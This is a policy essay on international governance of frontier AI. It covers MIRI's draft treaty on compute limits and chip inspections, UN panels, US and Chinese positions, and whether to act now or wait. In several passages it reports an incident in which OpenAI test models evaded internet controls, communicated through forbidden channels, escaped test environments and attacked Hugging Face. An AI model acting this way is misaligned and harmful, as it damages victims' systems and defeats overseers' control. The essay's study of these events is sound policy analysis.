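Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founder and its president argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

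The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban's threshold is one five-hundredth of the compute used in the example above, and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but they couldn't train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

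The rules for chips support these limits. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a registered site that inspectors can visit. Countries would submit their registers within 120 days and update them every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the registered sites, they could use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

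The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine these limits. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, spreads training over unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

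The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council in which each has a veto. A violation could lead to extra monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb data centres, even in countries that never joined. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment during that year.

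### Where the draft is weak

Scher and colleagues admit that small clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to locate. In an appendix, they estimate how long a cluster would take to reach the threshold for the ban and when governments could register clusters of that size.

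| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the draft, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. The second row is more worrying, because a government that kept 1,000 chips hidden could break the ban in under two weeks using about 1.4 MW of power, far too little for satellites to detect reliably. A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> may be low enough to be safe, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it against a determined state.

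Scher and colleagues also warn that their draft treaty would leave existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke it might need little time to build something dangerous. A small group might find a way to build AI with only ordinary computers, and intelligence agencies might not notice. The treaty could also help authoritarian governments, because it centralises computing and tracks researchers, although they think an unrestrained race would concentrate power more. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that further progress in AI could make it inadequate.

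Koopmanschap and Barten, who don't work at MIRI, reach a similar conclusion. They accept that MIRI's system could control the chips at registered sites, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. But they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds fall. They also find that the eight proposals they compared, including MIRI's, focus more on registered sites than on hidden ones. Their doubts about detection are more credible because neither is hostile to such treaties. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Koopmanschap helped write the "pause button" plan.

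Another flaw in MIRI's draft is that a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore have to rely mainly on their own spies to catch each other breaking the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

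### What compute monitoring misses

Limits on compute mostly apply to training, but models do harm when someone uses them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a meter designed to detect training would probably have shown nothing unusual. A data centre's power use also looks much the same whether its customers are asking a model for recipes or for weaknesses in an electricity grid.

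Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. When they wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models weren't capable enough for this to matter much. It matters more once models can do AI research, because a company could keep within every training limit and use its existing models to look for better algorithms. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on, so they would have to read the work or trust the company's own filters.

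Models that anyone can download would be even harder for inspectors to monitor. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions on home computers. Removing their safeguards also takes so little training that it would fall below any compute threshold. An agreement could still limit what developers train next, but models already in circulation would need other measures, such as better defences against misuse.

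### Secrets and sovereignty

An inspector who can see exactly what a chip is computing may also be able to steal that information, so companies would worry about their model weights and code, and governments about their military work. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly build and guard a small computer that analyses the data and reports only whether the operator kept the rules. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the machine, and nobody has yet tested such a system thoroughly.

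MIRI's draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and makes up for it with more automated checks. Without a concession like this, both countries' military and intelligence agencies would probably reject the treaty. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose a military site for its secret project.

Smaller countries would lose more independence. A university in Brazil with 16 H100s could reach the draft's lower threshold in about a week. To train anything larger, it would have to show its code and data to the treaty's staff and get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Brazil would have no such power over American or Chinese training runs. A treaty that covered only the largest runs would not affect the university, and satellites could help enforce it, but better algorithms would make its threshold too high within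 a few years.

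## What are international bodies doing now, and what do governments accept?

International bodies working on AI assess the science, hold meetings and compare ways of testing models. Almost none can compel anyone to do anything, and no international body can currently enter a data centre or demand a chip's records.

| Body | What it does | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses the evidence | Nobody |
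| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments, companies and others together to talk | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses the risks of general-purpose AI | Nobody |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Compares methods of testing models | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Sets duties on human rights and democracy | States that ratify it, but without penalties |
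| US–China incident channel | Lets each government alert the other | Nobody |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms, independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Like the UN's climate panel, it's supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

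The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas that range from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. It also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines around the world, and said that people rarely test whether they work, as WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports. An international panel could compare their results fairly cheaply, and no single government has much reason to do so. The first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human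 Understanding and Regulation*.

The panel also publishes short briefs. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, it had published one on the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is quick for a UN body, though describing an incident is much easier than getting governments to respond to it.

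Governments give up almost no power to the panel, but the United States still opposed it. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as a discussion among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Its chairs summarise what people said, but the Dialogue can't make rules. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

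### Three efforts outside the UN

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chairs both, which makes the two assessments less likely to become rivals but also makes each a weaker check on the other.

The network of AI safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The institutes run joint tests and try to agree on how to measure what a model can do. China is not a member, so the network can't settle how the two leading countries should test their models. Membership also doesn't give an institute the right to see a model. Britain's institute has tested American models before release because the companies agreed to it.

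The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these instruments that can create legal duties. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all signed. The convention comes into force after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A government that has signed but not ratified doesn't yet have to carry out the convention's duties.

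Even if fully ratified, the convention would do little about the dangers of frontier AI. It exempts national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. Each government also chooses whether to hold private companies directly to the convention's duties or deal with them in some other way. A training run like the one in country A would probably fall outside the convention.

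### What the Security Council heard

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Arab News notes that the Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. France argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to get. The Council would need a similar argument to declare an AI project a threat to the peace. But this meeting was only a briefing, and most of the briefers came from AI companies.

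According to dpa-AFX (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested evaluation systems that keep up with the technology, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

The ban would add very little by itself. Countries in the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop biological weapons by any method, and in 2004 the Security Council required every UN member to have laws that stop private groups from making them. But no treaty specifies what AI developers must do to help prevent this, such as which tests a model must pass before public release. The ban therefore depends on Amodei's testing standards, which governments will find harder to agree on.

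Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". His request may be a good idea, but it isn't much of a sacrifice, because large companies can usually afford to comply with standards, especially ones they helped to write.

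Bengio asked for more than either of them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for frontier AI to be licensed. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, without which governments can't report incidents consistently. He told the Council not to believe companies that claim to be trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He is right that nobody forces the companies to race, but as in a prisoner's dilemma, one company can't end the race by choosing differently.

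Clément Delangue of Hugging Face disagreed with the tone of the other briefers. He criticised "fear-based narratives" and said that the biggest risk is an imbalance of power, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* adds that the company relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue's view suits Hugging Face's business, which depends on open models. But the incident is a real example of a safeguard hindering a defender, although attackers can download the Chinese model too.

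Among the governments, France wanted the most from the UN. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for AI governance, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that companies can't be left to prevent disaster on their own, but he chose the G20, a group of large economies, as the forum. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to seek a single set of global safety standards, People Matters' *Tech leaders to UN* reports.

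Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China as well as the United States, though its declarations don't bind anybody.

Russia's position was closer to the American one than to the French. Its representative said each state should decide on its own controls, and any dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus. Two months later, Russia used the consensus rule to delay the talks on autonomous weapons.

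### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now calls superintelligence. The two men have given four reasons for their opposition.

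The United States objects to international control of AI partly on grounds of democratic accountability. Kratsios said that Americans' own representatives will regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their people, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He also said that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, so bodies like the UN should share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. In February he had argued that "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" would keep people from getting the benefits of AI, as quoted in The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Trump focused on the race with China, saying that whoever wins in superintelligence wins, that the United States leads China "by a lot", and that he intends to keep that lead.

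The argument from accountability is the best of these. Americans can vote out a senator who passes a bad AI law, but not an international official. Its weakness is that American AI also affects people who can't vote in American elections. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. The argument also assumes that American representatives will regulate AI, but Trump has argued that the country needs no new rules specific to it.

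The argument that governments can't govern what they don't understand is also fair, since the UN panel itself found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. But it's an odd reason to vote against a scientific panel. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said almost the same thing, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", to explain why the panel was needed.

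The AI race is the US government's reason for refusal that would be hardest to address. It would still refuse an accountable, expert and quick agency if that agency slowed American companies down.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he said the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation".

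His government does make agreements with smaller groups. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. The declaration doesn't limit what anyone may build. But the group already includes some of the countries essential to the chip supply chain, which a later American government would need for something like Belfield's chip agreement.

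### What China proposes

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. The plan is mainly about spreading AI, helping poorer countries use it, and coordinating rules and standards, rather than limiting the most capable systems.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a similar argument at the Security Council. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted countries to promote open-source AI, and warned that rival camps would end up with incompatible technical standards. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

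Critics in the West tend to see the proposed organisation as a bid for influence. The host country of an international body usually has some say over its staff and agenda, and poorer countries that adopted Chinese models through the new organisation might adopt Chinese standards as well, as has happened with facial recognition. The proposal also lets China look cooperative while the United States refuses to cooperate, and it requires very little of China.

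China may be sincere in wanting to keep the technology open, because it can't buy the best chips. Most of the countries it is addressing share that interest. China also regulates AI at home, with rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, so it isn't opposed to regulation as such.

Both readings are probably true. The terms of any agreement matter more than the motives, and the test would be whether China let foreign inspectors see its largest training runs. There is some reason to doubt it would, since it abstained in October's vote on autonomous weapons, where the rules would have restricted its own army.

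### A hotline for AI incidents

The most concrete agreement of the autumn involved only two governments, the United States and China. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council's meeting, and the two countries then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither defines an incident. Arab News reported that, before the summit, officials had discussed covering only incidents serious enough to affect national security.

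Its main use would be to stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose that an American company's agents escape from a test and shut down hospital computers in China. Chinese officials think there is a 70% chance that it was an accident and a 30% chance that it was deliberate. They also think that Washington would call to say it was an accident 80% of the time if that were true, and 40% of the time if it were lying. If the call comes, the probability of an accident rises to

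0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 82%.

If no call comes, it falls to about 44%. So not getting a call alarms them much more than getting one reassures them. Once a channel exists, each government therefore has a reason to use it even for embarrassing accidents. But the US government can only call if it knows what happened, which depends on American companies reporting to it quickly.

The channel reduces the chance of a disaster in which one country retaliates for something the other didn't do. That danger is separate from the race itself, which the channel doesn't slow because it leaves the payoffs in the racing game unchanged.

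Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was supposed to meet by November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would cover part of what the network of safety institutes does without China.

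Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, as 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп* reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but this is unconfirmed and the term is vague. It isn't clear whether the promised November exchange went beyond the leaders' own conversation.

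Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the things that could undo the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What both of them accept

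| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Voted against the UN panel, but will compare testing methods with China | Voted for the UN panel |
| Host talks | Yes, if they don't "drift towards global governance" | Yes |
| Set standards | With chosen partners, not through a global regulator | Wants compatible standards and an organisation to coordinate them |
| Report incidents | Yes, directly to China | Yes, directly to the United States |
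| Inspect or license | Rejects any global scheme of control | Puts access and development first |
| Prohibit | Has agreed to one narrow limit | Has agreed to the same limit |

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow limit is a statement, not a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. But neither loses anything by keeping to it, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. A ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons has the same advantage, so it is the most promising candidate for a second limit.

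The two governments accept talking, warning each other and perhaps comparing tests, and they prefer to do so without the UN. These steps fall far short of Bengio's licences and would not have stopped the training run in country A.

### Governance without the United States

Outside the United States, support for international rules on AI is broad but vague. The Center on International Cooperation reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September, up from five four years earlier. Whether these countries could go ahead without the United States depends on what they want to do.

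A scientific panel can work without American membership. American scientists can serve on it as individuals, and much of the research it needs is public. It would lack what companies know about their unreleased models, but American membership alone wouldn't give it that information.

Incident reporting would partly work because victims, not only developers, can report incidents. Australia disclosed the intrusion into its website without needing American permission. A shared register of such reports could show that the same kind of failure was happening in several countries. It would include attacks that victims noticed but miss those that a developer caught in time, which may be more useful for preventing the next attack.

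Rules on products may work better than expected because companies want customers. The European Union already requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based, and can fine those that don't. Other countries could increase the pressure by adopting the same rules. But a company can avoid these rules by keeping a model out of those markets, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm before it has any customers.

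A limit on training would fail, because a treaty without the United States would leave about three quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power unrestricted. Such a treaty would also widen the American lead by slowing everyone else, which gives China a good reason to stay out too.

The American refusal may not last. In 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, signed the Council of Europe's convention and hosted the first meeting of the safety institutes. Trump has two years left in office, and his party lost seats in November's midterm elections. His successor could join a panel or a reporting scheme that other countries had built, but would have to negotiate limits on training from the beginning, with both China and the American companies.

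## Should international bodies act now or wait?

Until Donald Trump leaves office in January 2029, governments that want international rules could either prepare for them or wait until the dangers are clearer. In the FutureScape survey, Robin Hanson and Pei Wang both favoured waiting, though neither rejected international action in principle.

### What waiting would save

Hanson reasoned that international bodies can coordinate only a little, so governments should save that ability for clear and important tasks. It depends partly on leaders' time, which is scarce. The Straits Times reported that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they also had to deal with drug controls and a worsening dispute over chips. Working on an AI treaty that neither side knew how to write would have left them less time for subjects on which they might agree. A failed treaty could also make governments slower to try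 again.

Rules written too early may be wrong, and international rules are hard to correct. Countries that wanted to study cannabis as a medicine had to work around the UN's classification of it for 59 years. National rules are easier to undo. In September 2024 Belfield listed an American executive order among the rules that had made regulation of frontier AI government policy, and Trump revoked the order four months later. Governments would have found it much harder to drop a treaty with the order's compute threshold, even as cheaper training made the threshold less useful.

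Wang wanted society to understand AI systems better before international bodies got involved. That is a good reason not to write detailed rules about how a model must work internally. But waiting only helps if somebody studies the systems in the meantime, and companies racing one another have little reason to pay for research that would mainly help regulators. An international body could pay for it, so Wang's objection is partly a reason to start that research now.

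Hanson's argument also assumes that cooperating now leaves governments less able to cooperate later, but sometimes it seems to make them more able. Ozone negotiators agreed only on research in Vienna in March 1985, and two and a half years later they agreed on a treaty that limited ozone-depleting chemicals. One success doesn't prove that practice was the cause, but the first agreement evidently didn't prevent a stronger one.

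### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the choice between acting early and acting late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while a technology is new enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

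Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today the harms are easy to measure, but change is difficult because so much else depends on cars.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe some of his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open. They add that a system of many small units leaves more choices than one that depends on a few very large ones.

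Frontier AI increasingly relies on enormous data centres that their owners will be reluctant to close. The size of these data centres makes AI hard to change but also easier to monitor, at least while the most capable models still need so many chips.

Croy objects that decisions which are easy to correct cost extra, and that nobody can tell how much extra to spend without some forecast of the harm. If people in 1908 couldn't foresee smog, they couldn't have known how much monitoring it was worth paying for. He concludes that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. AI clearly does, because people now know that agents can break into other companies' computers, but nobody can say what a model will be able to do in 2030.

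Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is often milder than Collingridge's wording implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, looks back over forty years of regulation and finds that societies have managed three groups of risks fairly well:

- risks from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, as when a new industrial process emits a known pollutant
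- risks from complex systems with safety built into their equipment and routines, such as civil aviation and nuclear power
- risks that come from scientific research itself and not from products already in use

Risks have been harder to manage when the harm happens in a new way, when it depends heavily on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is widespread and loosely defined.

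AI has features from both lists. An engineered virus would spread and kill in ways that doctors already understand, even if AI helped to design it. Training and testing at a few companies is research done in large facilities, where regulators could require precautions. But a system that escapes its developers' control would be a new kind of danger, and "AI" is very loosely defined. So the dilemma is a better argument for delaying rules about loss of control than for delaying rules about biological weapons.

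The same article points out that regulators usually start late and then catch up. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began limiting emissions. This approach can succeed only if the damage is gradual and reversible, as it is with car exhaust but not with a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

Governments that wait may also have to control dozens of developers instead of the handful they could deal with today. Brandt and Segal report that 54% of the foreign policy experts CFR surveyed expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only a few.

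### How long the warning has to be

Waiting is safe only if governments can build an institution after a clear warning and before the harm occurs. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957, a little over three and a half years later. If a clear warning about AI came in January 2027 and governments moved at the same speed, the new body would begin work in the summer of 2030.

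An international body that waits for a warning before acting might be too late to do much. The IAEA had only limited safeguards until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, more than sixteen years after Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech. At that speed, a warning about AI in January 2027 would lead to widespread inspections in the spring of 2043. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take "years or decades".

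Forecasts of when AI will become that capable vary by decades. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at every mainly non-physical job. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047.

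The table treats each of these dates as the year in which the danger arrives.

| Danger arrives in | A body like the early IAEA, open by summer 2030 | Inspections like those under the NPT, by spring 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | About two years late | About 15 years late |
| 2033 | About three years early | About ten years late |
| 2047 | About 17 years early | About four years early |
| 2050 | About 20 years early | About seven years early |

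The forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because AI could automate AI research without being better than professionals at everything else. Serious harm could also come before AI reaches either milestone, since Amodei's botnet, for example, wouldn't require either.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Over three and a half years, that length would grow about 650 to 1,450 times. An AI that could do a day's work when the talks began could do two and a half to six years' work by the time the agency opened. The estimate counts a task as one AI can complete if it succeeds half the time, and the trend may slow. Even a tenth of that improvement would leave negotiators regulating a very different technology from the one they began discussing.

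People can weigh the forecasts by how likely each is to be right. Suppose someone gives the fast forecasters a 30% chance of being right, and thinks the danger has a 50% chance of arriving before the summer of 2030 if they are right and a 2% chance if they are wrong. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16%. So even a person who mostly believes the slow forecasters should see roughly a one in six chance that a body begun in 2027 would open too late.

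Waiting for a clear sign of danger isn't safe even if dangerous AI is decades away, because the time between the sign and the harm matters more than the date of the harm. If dangerous AI arrives in 2050 and the first clear sign comes in 2049, a government that waits for the sign will act too late and won't have used the extra years that slow progress gave it to prepare.

An emergency halt could give governments some time after a warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years, which is a bit more than half the time it took to open the IAEA.

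### Waiting for an accident

More than 70% of CFR's experts considered a serious AI accident the event most likely to make governments act, though they weren't predicting that one would happen.

Nuclear power gives the best support for this view. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. But they could act that quickly because the IAEA already existed. It had staff to draft a treaty, meetings where governments could adopt it, and guidelines on reporting accidents that it had published in 1985. Governments would have far less to build on after an AI accident in 2027.

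The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small test of whether accidents bring action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, and broke into both OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. The research organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

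CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged inside OpenAI more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July, after the attack had caused damage.

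The first signs came about two months before the harm, whereas the IAEA took three and a half years to set up. Nobody outside OpenAI had any warning. A company may see early signs and not recognise or report them, though people who want to wait for a clear sign usually imagine one that the whole world can see. Unless companies have to report early signs, governments can't count on hearing anything before the harm.

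After the attack, the UN's scientific panel wrote a brief about it, and the Security Council held its September meeting. That month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Seven weeks later, on 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing it. It's hard to tell how much of this the attack caused, since France had its own reasons for a Security Council debate and Trump and Xi's summit covered many other topics.

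No government proposed international inspections as a result, and no treaty now requires anyone to report a similar incident. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that even in the United States, no federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents to the government. Bills that would have required it stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator about them.

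The small responses to the attack on Hugging Face don't refute CFR's experts, because they were talking about a serious accident and the attack hurt nobody. But waiting for a serious accident to prompt action means accepting a lot of harm first, and the world might not be able to recover from it.

Governments may also respond to a different danger from the one that alarmed people. After the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The agreement also wouldn't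 have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve the military.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes involving military AI will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted people to work out concrete scenarios now instead of waiting for that error.

### Tasks that are clear enough

When Hanson answered Emerj, he thought nobody could yet identify a clear and important task for international bodies in AI. Several possible tasks have appeared since.

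Incident notification is the clearest case for acting now. A government doesn't need to understand how a model works to report that one has broken into somebody's computers, so even Wang's objection hardly applies. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. If the US–China channel covered only attacks on victims outside the company, it would have left out the escapes inside OpenAI in May, which were the most useful warning. Aviation authorities track failures that kill nobody, which is partly why flying is so safe. An AI register should include near misses too, though companies will want to report as few of them as possible.

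Most of the work would have to start domestically because, as Delo points out, neither the US nor the Chinese government is sure to get the necessary information from its own companies. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to learn of such incidents, but it isn't a regulator. China has much more legal power over its companies, but it has spread responsibility across several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill.

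Shared testing is almost as clear a task. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Agreeing on how to run dangerous tests safely seems more urgent, since the OpenAI attack happened during a test of a model that nobody outside the company could use. Common rules could cover how to isolate a test network, how many agents may run at once and who has to watch them. These precautions reveal little about how to build a better model, so rivals should find them easier to share than most things.

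The institutions that would do the testing are weak and uneven. According to Delo, the main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. China has no central institute for AI safety, and many of its best experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced model. An international exchange of tests would be more useful if the American and Chinese governments first paid for people to run them.

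A ban on AI-made biological weapons is the most important of the four tasks but not the clearest. It is hard to decide what developers must do, because the knowledge that helps people make these weapons also helps them make vaccines. Governments could act sooner on the physical steps of making a weapon, such as by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would work whether or not the customer had used AI, and they wouldn't require understanding any model.

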